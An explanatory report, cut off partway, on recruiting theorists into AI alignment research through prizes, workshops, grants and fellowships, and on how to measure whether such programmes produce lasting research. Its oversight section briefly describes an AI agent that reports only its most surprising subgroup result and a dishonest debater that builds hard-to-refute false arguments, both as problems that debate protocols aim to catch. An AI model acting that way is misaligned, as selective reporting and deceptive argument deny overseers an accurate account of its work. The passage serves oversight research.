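# Which ways of recruiting theorists produce sustained AI alignment research: the evidence on prizes, workshops, grants and fellowships

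## Why alignment funders recruit theorists, and the four means they use

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and to keep them under human control as they become more capable. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), told a conference in October 2025 that alignment means ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. He then raised questions that this definition leaves open, asking which humans, on what topics, and what "want" means. Edmund Lau wrote up the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*.

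Most progress in AI alignment so far has come from experiments, in which researchers train models, probe them and publish what works. Since 2023 funders and research groups have also tried to recruit theorists, meaning researchers who mainly produce proofs, formal models or conceptual analysis, and who trained in a field such as complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs), mathematics, physics, economics or philosophy. The funders use prizes, workshops, grants and fellowships, and now spend substantial sums on them. In September 2026 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch of Berkeley founded a Mathematical AI Safety Institute to employ dozens of theorists, with an initial ten million dollars from the American funder Coefficient Giving, as Jackson reported in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (2026). Nobody has yet established which of these four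 means leads people to keep working on alignment after the event or funding ends.

### Can a weak judge check a stronger system?

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, so somebody has to decide which answers are good. This gets hard once the system knows more than the judge, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and write up only the most surprising one, and an expert reading the finished paper could easily miss this selective reporting.

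Irving and colleagues proposed one approach, called debate, in 2018. Two powerful AI systems argue over whether an answer is right. Each attacks the weak points in the other's case until the dispute narrows to one small claim that a person can check.

An example from Li and colleagues helps show what a theorist adds. Suppose the defending system claims that a statistical assumption is sound because most published papers, two thirds of them, support it. If at most half actually do, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. A challenger that picks a paper at random from the two thirds then has a chance of at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 of finding a misreported one. Ten independent picks would find one at least 94 per cent of the time, however many papers there are. Now suppose the defender claims only 50 papers out of 99. One misreported paper is enough to overturn the majority, and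 the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, the challenger may object that an argument is this fragile, and the defender then loses.

A quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity (ρ) extends the rule to arguments of any form. It measures how easily errors in the sub-claims overturn the conclusion, and is 4 in the two-thirds case and 50 in the 50-of-99 case. If an argument is d steps deep and every step has sensitivity at most ρ, one pass of the debate exposes a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so some multiple of ρ^d passes is enough. Checking everything takes q^d checks, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. For three steps with q = 99 and ρ = 4, the debate needs 64 passes (times a modest factor), while checking everything takes 970,299 checks.

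They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, something to query without any knowledge of how it works. A more powerful form of debate would therefore have to give up that assumption. It's hard to see how an experiment could have established this.

Work on this problem has alternated between theory and experiment. The 2018 protocol assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that, without that assumption, a dishonest debater can easily build a false argument whose flaw an equally strong opponent cannot find in reasonable time. UK AISI credits experimental work with revealing this. Theorists then produced a protocol for a limited class of problems and, in 2025, prover-estimator debate, which covers problems that split into sub-problems in a stable way. Li and colleagues cover the same class as prover-estimator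 debate but with a stronger guarantee, that honest play wins on each individual question whatever the other side does.

These theorems do not amount to a safe AI system. They concern questions with a definite right answer, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that anybody can write down such an answer to the main question. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he asks how one would formalise the statement that an AI will be nice, and suspects that this is most of the problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the literature generally assumes the correct answers belong to a known class of computational difficulty, when any theory of oversight should start from learning. Another question is whether debate helps a judge at all in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this by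 comparing the labels a weaker judge gives after a debate with those it gives after reading the answer alone or hearing from a single adviser. The paper also cites 2025 work on four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in strength, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger, which is a fair part of the reason for wanting proofs.

### Why funders look outside the field

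Irving estimated that alignment had received a few thousand person-years of effort to date, most of it in a handful of approaches. He hoped that a few ideas could achieve a lot, as they had in theoretical computer science, where public-key cryptography grew out of the observation that some operations are easy to do and hard to undo. The example calls for some caution, because it was picked out after it succeeded and doesn't show how often newcomers to a field bring such an insight. Irving also acknowledged a real chance that none of the bets will succeed.

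A second reason is that experiments may not provide enough assurance. AISI's alignment team thinks that evidence from today's models may be too weak to justify confidence in future ones, and that full formal verification may be too hard. It therefore seeks a middle option it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process with enough good data, time and model capacity will produce a system that meets a stated specification. Aaronson similarly worries that methods that merely happen to work will stop working when they are most needed.

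Complexity theorists are trained to produce worst-case proofs, but nobody knows yet how useful these will be for alignment. Irving sketched two possibilities. Training may push capable systems to exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, in which case a defence has to hold in the worst case. Or alignment may be more like a search for a good region of behaviour, with some tolerance for error, where partial solutions add up and an engineer's habits work well enough. Worst-case proofs ought to matter far more if the first possibility is right.

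AISI staff decide whom to recruit by sketching a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), looking for gaps, and trying to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing discipline. They then look for people with the right expertise who don't work on alignment, and fund them. The team believes the field already has enough problems for ten times as many theorists. This is the recruiter's own estimate and isn't based on a count, and the team concedes that many of its listed problems are not yet concrete enough to work on.

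Aaronson's experience does not fit that estimate well. He came to alignment from quantum computing and spent two years on leave at OpenAI, but he still says the central difficulty is finding good problems, and he asks alignment researchers to send him some. There may be plenty of problems about debate and few elsewhere, or problems that look well posed to AISI may look less so to the people who have to solve them.

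AISI has at least put its wants in writing. It runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that made its first awards in February 2026, and the fund's research agenda has a section for each discipline. In UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* the sections run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven, in this order:

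1. information theory and cryptography
2. computational complexity theory
3. economic theory and game theory
4. probabilistic methods
5. learning theory
6. evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. cognitive science
8. interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings)
9. benchmark design and evaluation
10. methods for post-training and elicitation
11. AI control (ways to stop a system from doing harm even if it tries to)

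This scale ranks the areas by abstraction, not importance. AISI chose areas that it thinks the safety community underrates. It cautions that some sections are longer because its teams and collaborators have worked on those subjects, which is why so many of the questions concern debate.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* has ten questions on debate protocols alone, and a complexity theorist could start on some of them immediately. For example, the computation needed for prover-estimator debate includes separate factors for the argument's depth, branching, stability and allowed error, and AISI wants someone to remove one of these factors or prove it necessary. On the same page, AISI also asks for a formal definition of honesty that demands less than correctness, so that a system could still return its best guess where no protocol can guarantee the right answer. Writing that definition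 takes a view about what matters for safety as well as technical skill. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI asks economists for incentives and mechanisms that steer strategic AI agents towards good outcomes.

### What each of the four means buys

A prize pays for a result once someone has produced it. The current example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks. Entrants to its 2026 contest receive the weights of a randomly generated network and have to estimate the network's average output within a fixed computing budget. ARC promised at least $100,000 in total, which rose to more than $150,000 in June, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). A contest like this runs for months and suits people at almost any career stage, since the leaderboard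 scores only their algorithms. ARC says it is running the contest because outsiders might improve on its methods and because it wants to find out how far language models can get on such a problem. Neither aim requires contestants to keep working on alignment afterwards. If a prize does produce lasting work, it will be because a contestant became interested in the problem, which ARC has not promised will happen.

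Workshops bring theorists into contact with alignment research for a few days. ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment, runs for about five days, and participants propose and lead the sessions. It planned for 150 to 200 people in 2026, with free tickets and travel money for those who need it. AISI held a three-day, invitation-only conference in London in October 2025. One of its core themes was increasing the number of experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory who work on safety, including newcomers (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). Workshops can also be held where theorists already meet. *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* held sessions on three days of STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Of the four means, only workshops require almost nothing of a tenured professor. Their backers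 count on some participants leaving with a problem to work on or a co-author.

A grant pays for years of a group's time. In its first round, the Alignment Project awarded between £50,000 and £1 million per project, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and it can add computing credits and the help of an AISI researcher. Grants suit people who already have a post and can hire. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants need the authority to apply on behalf of an institution. They don't need a record in alignment, because AISI expects to need researchers who have never considered the topic. Aaronson has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a group in Austin, and he has used it to advertise for doctoral students and for postdocs on two-year terms. The most persuasive argument for grants is that a student who writes a thesis on alignment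 may well keep working on it after the grant ends. AISI asks for a final report when a project is completed, which is too early to tell whether anyone has continued in alignment.

A fellowship pays for one person to work with a mentor for several months. PIBBSS, which has brought people from other disciplines into AI safety since 2022, takes about 20 fellows at a time for roughly three months. It is aimed at doctoral students and postdocs and pays $3,000 a month plus housing and a return flight. Stipends for a cohort come to about $180,000, excluding housing, flights and the mentors' time. One grant at the Alignment Project's usual ceiling would cover stipends for more than a hundred fellows. ARC offers a similar ten-week visiting post for people with a strong mathematical background, and says it hopes to make full-time offers to those who fit. Backers of fellowships expect lasting work because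 fellows are young enough to change direction and leave with a project, a mentor and sometimes a job.

### Three outcomes and a twelve-month rule

Programmes this different can be compared on three outcomes: participants' further alignment publications, the new students they take on to work on alignment, and their collaborations with safety teams (groups working on alignment inside an AI company, a government institute or a dedicated non-profit). These outcomes don't suit every participant equally. For example, a professor with a grant is more or less paid to take on students, which a doctoral student on a fellowship can't do. Collaborations are easier to see from outside because papers list their authors. The paper by Li and colleagues, for instance, has three authors at universities and one at Google DeepMind.

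The working definition of sustained research is new public alignment work that appears at least twelve months after the programme's event or support ended. The delay is meant to exclude papers that the programme paid for or that were nearly finished when it closed. Twelve months is a convention, and a mathematician could fairly object that a hard theorem takes longer. Because the work must be public, a fellow who joins a company's safety team and publishes nothing will count as having left alignment research.

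For many of the programmes that now attract attention, the twelve months were not up in December 2026.

| Programme | Event or support ended | Twelve months on |
|---|---|---|
| ILIAD, first conference | 3 September 2024 | September 2025 |
| ILIAD, second conference | 29 August 2025 | August 2026 |
| AISI's Alignment Conference | 31 October 2025 | October 2026 |
| Workshop at STOC | 24 June 2026 | June 2027 |
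| ILIAD, third conference | 7 August 2026 | August 2027 |
| ARC's estimation contest | 19 September 2026, as first announced | September 2027 |
| PIBBSS fellowship in Cape Town | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| Alignment Project, first grants | awarded 20 February 2026 | February 2027 at the very earliest |

AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* gives the contest's closing date, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the date of the grants. PIBBSS's summer 2026 cohort and the three-month applied mathematics fellowship that ILIAD planned for autumn 2026 are also too recent to show whether they produce sustained research. Tsimerman and Critch's institute doesn't begin its first research semester until January 2027. Among these, only the first ILIAD conference and the early PIBBSS cohorts are clearly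 old enough to judge.

The rule can also confirm success sooner than failure. Someone who attended the second ILIAD conference could have passed with a paper in September 2026, but publishing nothing in the three months after the one-year mark would be weak evidence of failure. Grants have the longest wait, because the year is counted from the end of the funding. A three-year award made in February 2026 could not meet the test before February 2030.

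## How to count follow-on research and separate it from selection

To judge whether a programme led to sustained research, an evaluator has to find out what the participants did afterwards and estimate how much of it they would have done anyway. Public records show much of what participants did, but AI safety programmes have barely begun to make that estimate. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them, including PIBBSS, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published any comparison group. Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking its participants.

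A hypothetical fellowship admits 40 theorists at $30,000 each and keeps a record of 30 near-misses, the applicants it only just turned down. Two years after the fellowship ends, 32 of the 40 fellows (80%) and 18 of the 30 near-misses (60%) are still active in alignment. All these numbers, and the later variations on them, are made up.

### Tracing the participants

The evaluator should list who took part before looking up what anybody did next. Otherwise the list tends to shrink to the people the organisers still hear from. Suppose 32 of the 40 fellows are active now, and five of the other eight left halfway through. The correct rate is 80%, but an evaluator who drops those five on the grounds that they never really took part gets 32 out of 35, or 91%. Workshops also need a rule, for instance on whether someone who came for one afternoon counts as a participant.

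Applicants who narrowly missed a place go on the list at the same time. According to Thomas-Walters, all 17 programmes score their applicants and hold their contact details, so they could do this now. But applicants supplied that information for an admissions decision, so a programme needs either fresh consent or a documented legal assessment before using it to study their careers, and it should replace names with codes. People who declined a place need a separate list, because they were good enough to get in and may have had a better option. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program*, a 2026 follow-up of a biomedical scheme, puts people who declined in the same comparison group as rejected interviewees.

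The evaluator should also fix the time window in advance. Applicants who narrowly missed admission have no fellowship to finish, so the window should start on the same date for both groups. Thomas-Walters proposes checking on everyone eighteen months after the admissions decision. For a fellowship that starts promptly and lasts six months, this is twelve months after it ends.

The length of follow-up can affect publication counts more than the choice of programme does. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with AI safety mentors, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Among respondents from the older cohorts, 56 of 73 reported a publication since the programme, compared with 12 of 33 from the two newest. The most likely reason is that the newer fellows had had less time to publish.

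Theorists probably need a longer follow-up window than most researchers, since hard theorems take time. Journals can add months of delay, which the evaluator can avoid by dating work from its first public version. A single early cutoff would still favour programmes whose participants write quick papers, so it seems safer to report the count at one, two and three years.

Next the evaluator searches for each person's work, using several sources because no single one is enough. arXiv holds preprints, OpenReview holds submissions to machine learning conferences and workshops, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are large indexes that group papers by author. Some conceptual alignment work appears in none of these because the researchers post it only on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. An evaluator who relies on bibliographic databases will record those researchers as having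 stopped. Forum posts range from complete proofs to two paragraphs of speculation, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand which kinds of post count as research.

Shared names cause further errors. An index can split one person's papers across several profiles, or combine several people's papers in one. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAlex profile for a Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications. In *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, Porter (2026) compared author profiles with the records of 30 institutions. Those records confirmed 50.4% of the publications that OpenAlex assigned to the researchers, and 69.6% of those that Dimensions, a rival index, assigned. Porter works for Digital Science, which makes Dimensions. Some unconfirmed papers may also be correctly assigned, because an institution's records may be incomplete. Still,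 the figures are low enough that anyone using an OpenAlex profile should check it.

Lumping different people's papers into one profile is particularly dangerous here because, as Porter notes, the profile can look like that of someone who has changed fields. A programme that recruits mathematicians into alignment counts such a change as success, so a namesake who works on AI safety can make a participant who left look like a success. Splitting one person's papers across profiles hides real successes. OpenAlex groups papers partly by publication history and citation links, and a mathematician's first alignment paper may share neither with their earlier work.

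ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves, sometimes helps. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) found one for about 56% of the author-paper pairs in a large collection of transport research, and noted that OpenAlex occasionally attaches an ORCID to the wrong person. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Convergence among Collaborating Scholars* (2026) reports that OpenAlex lacked some authors who had published only one paper, so newcomers are easy to miss. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) found papers that OpenAlex held but did not show on their author's page. With only 70 people to trace, the evaluator can avoid most of these errors by starting from each person's own website or CV and using the indexes to fill gaps.

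### Deciding what counts as alignment

The evaluator also needs a written rule for what counts as alignment, and its wording can decide whether theorists count at all. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published a detailed rule in *How we define AI safety tools*. The rule covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness to noisy data, biased training sets and explainability, much of which alignment researchers would leave out.

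Yet the same definition normally excludes research agendas and theoretical work on what fairness or ethics is. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify, and annotators leave out anything whose relevance to AI is unclear. A statistician's paper on making an image classifier robust to noise would therefore count, but an economist's paper that proves a general theorem about delegating to a better-informed agent and barely mentions AI probably wouldn't.

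Counting papers by keyword rewards relabelling, where researchers describe their existing work as alignment research to qualify for money. For example, they can add a paragraph on AI safety to a paper on multi-agent learning. A better test is to compare the paper with the author's earlier ones and check whether the problem and main result have changed, or only the introduction. Relabelled work may still be useful to alignment, but the recruitment programme is unlikely to have caused it.

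This test takes judgement, so two people should apply it separately and report how often they disagree. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a similar preregistered protocol, with at least 30 alignment papers, yes-or-no criteria and double coding. It concerns research practice, and its four sub-areas don't include theory, but an evaluator could copy the method. Ideally the coders wouldn't know which authors were fellows and which were near-misses, which would require removing the acknowledgements, since fellows often thank the programme there.

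Students and co-authors take more work to count. Bibliographic indexes list authors but not supervisors, so the evaluator has to look for students on group websites, in theses and in acknowledgements. A student should count only if the thesis or papers pass the same written rule. Affiliations printed on papers are only a starting point for counting collaborations with safety teams, because they don't show how much each organisation contributed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a study of three large machine learning conferences, found Google DeepMind affiliations on 107 safety papers but treated the company as the lead organisation on only 42. It would help to record whether the participant led the work or was one of many authors.

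Some people will leave no trace, and the evaluator should report them separately instead of counting them as inactive. Programmes tend to keep in touch with alumni and lose track of the people they rejected. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) surveyed one fellowship and got replies from 59% of alumni but only 43% of unsuccessful applicants. Suppose that four of the twelve near-misses counted as inactive in the invented case were untraceable. If all four had kept publishing, perhaps under a pseudonym on a forum, 22 of the 30 near-misses (73%) would be active, and the gap with the fellows would shrink from 20 points to 7.

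### What the existing datasets can add

Several groups already count AI safety papers, but none of their datasets labels people as theorists, and they identify new entrants only indirectly. ETO's Research Almanac applies the definition above to a large collection of English-language articles. ETO trained its classifier on labels produced by keyword rules and similar shortcuts, and kept only rules for which at least 74% of the flagged articles were relevant. The Almanac gives results by topic, country and organisation but not by person, and according to its *Documentation*, licences prevent ETO from releasing the underlying data. An outside evaluator therefore can't use the Almanac to follow anyone's career. The latest update, which ETO describes in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, stops at 2024, too early for most of the programmes at issue.

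The conference study, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, is more recent and more open, with public data that list each paper. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026 by title and abstract, and found 2,328 on AI safety. Only 27 of these fall under agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and 164 under scalable oversight. The dataset leaves out workshop papers, preprints and forum posts, and doesn't cover conferences such as STOC, where a complexity theorist might prefer to publish, so these figures shouldn't be read as a full count of theorists.

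A co-authorship study comes closer to tracking individuals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who has written with whom on AI safety and AI ethics. To keep the network manageable, it drops everyone with a single paper, which leaves 4,564 authors, or 22%. Most new entrants will be among those dropped. The figure is still a useful warning that one-off papers are common, since nearly four in five authors in the dataset had written only one.

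An evaluator may be able to build something better from ETO's overlay for OpenAlex, a set of subject labels that anyone can attach to OpenAlex records. The evaluator could look for people with many papers in a field such as combinatorics who then published their first paper with the safety label. This would roughly identify new theorists, including those who came without any programme. It would also inherit every naming error in OpenAlex, and ETO's *Documentation* for the overlay warns that the labels are imprecise and missing for some works.

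### Why a high retention rate may mean little

Even if the tracing was accurate and 80% of the fellowship's past participants were still working on AI safety at the stated date, admissions could explain most of that retention rate. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes an application form that asked how long people had engaged with AI safety and through which courses and organisations. The form also tested whether applicants ranked the risks of AI in the same order as a reference list. An unsigned analysis of five cohorts by MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. These are sensible things for a fellowship to look for, but they also favour people who were likely to stay in the field anyway.

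Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of respondents to a MATS alumni survey said they would have taken part without any stipend. Selection for existing interest should be weaker where organisers seek out people who have never considered alignment, as AISI says it wants to do. But a complexity theorist who accepts an invitation to a safety conference has already shown more interest than one who ignores it.

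Survivorship bias adds to the problem, because people who are still in the field are easier to reach and have more reason to answer a survey about it. Thomas-Walters found a published response rate for only two of the 17 programmes, and the one for MATS was 46%. If 46% of a cohort reply and 80% of those are active, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on how many of the rest are active. Searching papers for acknowledgements of a programme has the same flaw, because it can only find people who published.

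One person may also pass through several programmes. If the organisers of a workshop, a fellowship and a grant each list the same mathematician as a success, adding up their totals counts that person three times. This is a practical concern in this field, where one volunteer has compiled more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships. The evaluator should record every programme each person attended, with dates, and count the person once.

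The whole field has also grown very fast since 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds that safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 (1.5% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of that year's three conferences still to come. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, uses a broader definition and reports a 312% increase between 2018 and 2023. A theorist who attended a workshop in 2023 was therefore much more likely to write a safety paper by 2026, whether or not the workshop had any effect. Of the 954 conference papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a detectable link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list. The search misses some links, but most people now seem to enter the field by other routes. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the programme with this general growth. Near-misses from the same application round are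 a better comparison group because they were exposed to the same growth.

### Comparing participants with what would have happened

The effect on a participant is that person's outcome with the programme minus the outcome without it. Write Y(1) for the first and Y(0) for the second, each equal to 1 if the person is active at the end of the window and 0 otherwise. Nobody can observe both for the same person. What the evaluator sees is the gap between two groups, which breaks down as follows:

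observed gap = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among fellows + (average Y(0) among fellows − average Y(0) among near-misses)

The first term is the programme's effect on its fellows. The part in brackets is the selection effect, the difference that would have existed without the programme. In the invented case, the gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points. If 60% of the fellows would have stayed active anyway, the programme caused the whole gap. If 70% would have, the programme accounts for 10 points and selection for the other 10. The data would be the same in both cases, so they can't show how much of the gap the programme caused.

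The easiest way to estimate the missing number is to ask participants. In a report that Ryan Kidd of MATS quoted in reply to the audit, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The figure is hard to use because it pools two answers that mean quite different things. Participants also have little basis for judging what they would have done otherwise, and they may feel grateful to the programme. If 16 of the 32 active fellows in the invented case said they owed their place in the field to the fellowship, the implied effect would be 40 percentage points, double the gap between fellows and near-misses. Self-reports are more useful for learning how a programme helped, for example through a co-author or a reference.

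Matched controls are people who didn't take part but resemble those who did in discipline, career stage, past publications and earlier alignment work. They are often the only choice for an open prize contest, which turns nobody away. But interest in alignment can be matched only if it has already left a public trace. Pion and Cordray (2008), in *The Burroughs Wellcome Career Award in the Biomedical Sciences*, applied a more elaborate version of matching to a prestigious award and concluded that removing all the selection bias was nearly impossible. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* compares 55 fellows with 47 other applicants who were similar in sex, seniority and research area, but the fellows had tended to apply earlier (28 applied in 2014 or 2015, compared with 15 of the others). In a field growing as fast as AI safety, that difference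 in timing alone could produce a gap in research output.

A near-miss comparison accounts for interest better, because everyone in it applied. In its strict form, regression discontinuity, the evaluator ranks applicants by score and looks for a jump in later outcomes at the admissions cutoff. The evaluator assumes that applicants just above and just below the cutoff differ mainly by luck. Thomas-Walters thinks this holds for AI safety programmes, and cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues. The average rating hardly changed over time, but individual ratings changed a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale.

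Data from the programmes also suggest that application ratings only weakly predict later performance. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that applicants rated "neutral" made up 25% of the participants on an alignment course and 20% of those who turned out to be strong. MATS found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. But mentors rated only the applicants who got in, and this narrower range makes any score look like a worse predictor than it is. The mentors were also rating research quality, not how likely someone was to stay in alignment.

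### Why near-misses still leave some selection in

The invented comparison uses all 40 fellows and all 30 near-misses, however far they ranked from the cutoff. If the ranking is any good, the fellows as a group were better prospects to begin with. Comparing only the last ten people admitted with the first ten refused would be fairer, but with the same percentages, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −19 to 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. Even for the full groups, it runs from about −2 to 42 points (20 plus or minus 21.5, rounded outwards), so the data are compatible with no effect.

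The evaluator would need about 80 people in each group to detect a true 20-point difference four times out of five, and nearly 300 in each to detect a 10-point difference. Few fellowships are large enough. MATS made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort and put 63 more applicants on a waiting list. With groups of that size, the invented percentages would give an interval of roughly 6 to 34 points. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

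Selectors also consider things the score leaves out. In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) studied fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health. Its institutes did not always fund applications in order of score, because staff could pass over a better-scored proposal for one that suited their institute's priorities. The researchers judged that this limited the regression discontinuity method and turned to matching applicants on scores and other characteristics. MATS has no single cutoff either, because each mentor's stream ranks its own applicants in the final stage. A mentor who prefers a candidate because they have asked good questions about debate for a year is selecting for sustained interest, which also predicts who will stay in the field.

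Rejection also makes some applicants act differently than they would have if the programme had never existed. Some will be discouraged and give up on alignment, which makes the programme look better than it is. Others find an alternative. Heggeness and colleagues point out that unsuccessful applicants often got postdoctoral training by other means. If half the near-misses in the invented case went on to a rival fellowship, the 20-point gap would measure the value of this fellowship over the next best option. That number may be useful to a funder choosing between two similar fellowships, but it probably understates what fellowships achieve as a whole.

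Choosing at random among qualified applicants removes the selection effect on average. If the organisers had drawn the 40 fellows at random from 70 people who all met the standard, the bracketed term in the equation would be zero apart from chance. But the interval would be just as wide, and the 30 who weren't drawn could still join other programmes. Kidd objects that MATS mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and that the most important results take six to eighteen months to appear, which he thinks is too long to wait. Admitting the clear favourites and drawing lots only among borderline applicants would partly meet the first objection, but it would show the effect only for those borderline applicants.

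This limitation applies equally to near-miss comparisons, and people disagree about how much it matters. In the discussion of the audit, a contributor who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, argued that a course of 15 exists mainly for its best three participants, and a comparison at the cutoff doesn't measure the effect on them. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar point from another commenter, argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Neither offered data. For theorists, the answer may depend on how the programme finds them. An outstanding mathematician who applies to an alignment fellowship would probably have entered the field anyway, but one whom a funder approaches unprompted might not have. Invitation-only workshops may therefore have their largest effect on people for whom no near-miss exists. Near-miss comparisons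 are more promising for grant rounds, since a funder such as the Alignment Project could follow up applicants it shortlisted but didn't fund.

Kidd also says that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety sooner, and a comparison at a single date can miss this. If the near-misses catch up after three years, the gap at that point is zero, even though the fellows did two extra years of work. Recording the date of each person's first alignment paper would show the difference.

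### What an additional researcher costs

The invented fellowship cost 40 × $30,000 = $1.2 million. That is $37,500 for each of the 32 active alumni, the figure a programme would naturally report in a funding application. But if the near-misses are a fair guide, 24 of the 40 would have been active anyway, so the fellowship added eight active alumni at a cost of $150,000 each.

| Assumed share of fellows active without the programme | Additional active researchers | Cost of each |
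|---|---|---|
| 0% (nobody would have stayed) | 32 | $37,500 |
| 60% (same as the near-misses) | 8 | $150,000 |
| 70% (some selection remains) | 4 | $300,000 |
| 80% (selection explains everything) | 0 | no finite cost |

A funder that divides the budget by the number of active alumni implicitly assumes the first row. Sampling error widens the range further. At the upper end of the 95% interval, each additional researcher costs about $72,000, and at the lower end the programme added nobody. This uncertainty makes it risky to rank fellowships against workshops or grants by cost per active alumnus, a measure on which a cheap event full of people who already work on alignment would score very well.

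An additional active participant doesn't always give the field another researcher, either. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the job. A fellow hired by a safety team may have beaten a candidate who was nearly as strong, whereas a tenured professor who takes up alignment already has a post and so displaces nobody.

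## Prizes and contests

A prize can justify its cost by getting a problem solved, showing an organisation whom to hire, or bringing someone into alignment who would otherwise have worked on something else. Only the last adds a researcher, and it is also the hardest to establish, because an open contest has no narrowly rejected applicants to compare with the entrants.

There have been five contests for theoretical work on alignment since 2017. The figures below come from the organisers, except the number of entrants in 2026, which a participant reported.

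| Contest | Entries | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | over 40 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round (2018) | 10 | $20,000 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2022) | 197 | $274,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2023) | 118 | $61,000 to the seven main winners |
| Matrix completion (2023) | no complete solutions | $1,500, out of $10,000 offered |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge (2026) | 311 entrants in Phase 1 | more than $150,000 offered |

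### Would the winners have done the work anyway?

Paul Christiano funded the AI Alignment Prize, which opened in November 2017. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *Announcement* that it had drawn more than 40 entries by the end of December, far more than they had hoped. They raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000, named six winners, and opened a second round that ran until the end of March 2018.

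The fourth round ran from July to December 2018 and drew only 10 entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave $7,500 to Alexander Turner for a way of penalising an AI system's side effects, and the same to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about (*Announcement*). Ryan Carey and Wei Dai received $2,500 each. The organisers then closed the prize because participation had slowed from round to round. The second and third rounds presumably drew between 10 and 40 entries each. A commenter on the closing announcement counted 16 awards in all, which leaves six for those two rounds.

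Low pay doesn't explain the decline very well. The first round paid less than $375 per entry on average and the fourth paid $2,000, although entrants couldn't have known how few rivals they would have. One of the organisers thought the novelty had worn off. He also said that nobody does good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. An entrant suggested that newcomers had entered early on, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. He had felt that way himself in the second round.

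Commenters also disagreed about whether the prize had caused any new work. One called it a failure because it rewarded work that would have happened anyway. Another went through the 16 awards and said that, as far as he could see, no winner had a full-time project outside alignment; they either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention.

Turner replied that this was wrong in his case. During the third round he was doing research on computational molecule design and finishing his coursework. He developed his entry, an idea he called whitelisting, in five to ten spare hours a week, on walks and in dull classes. A second piece took about 13 hours, including five to find the solution. He had no research funding during the school year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant.

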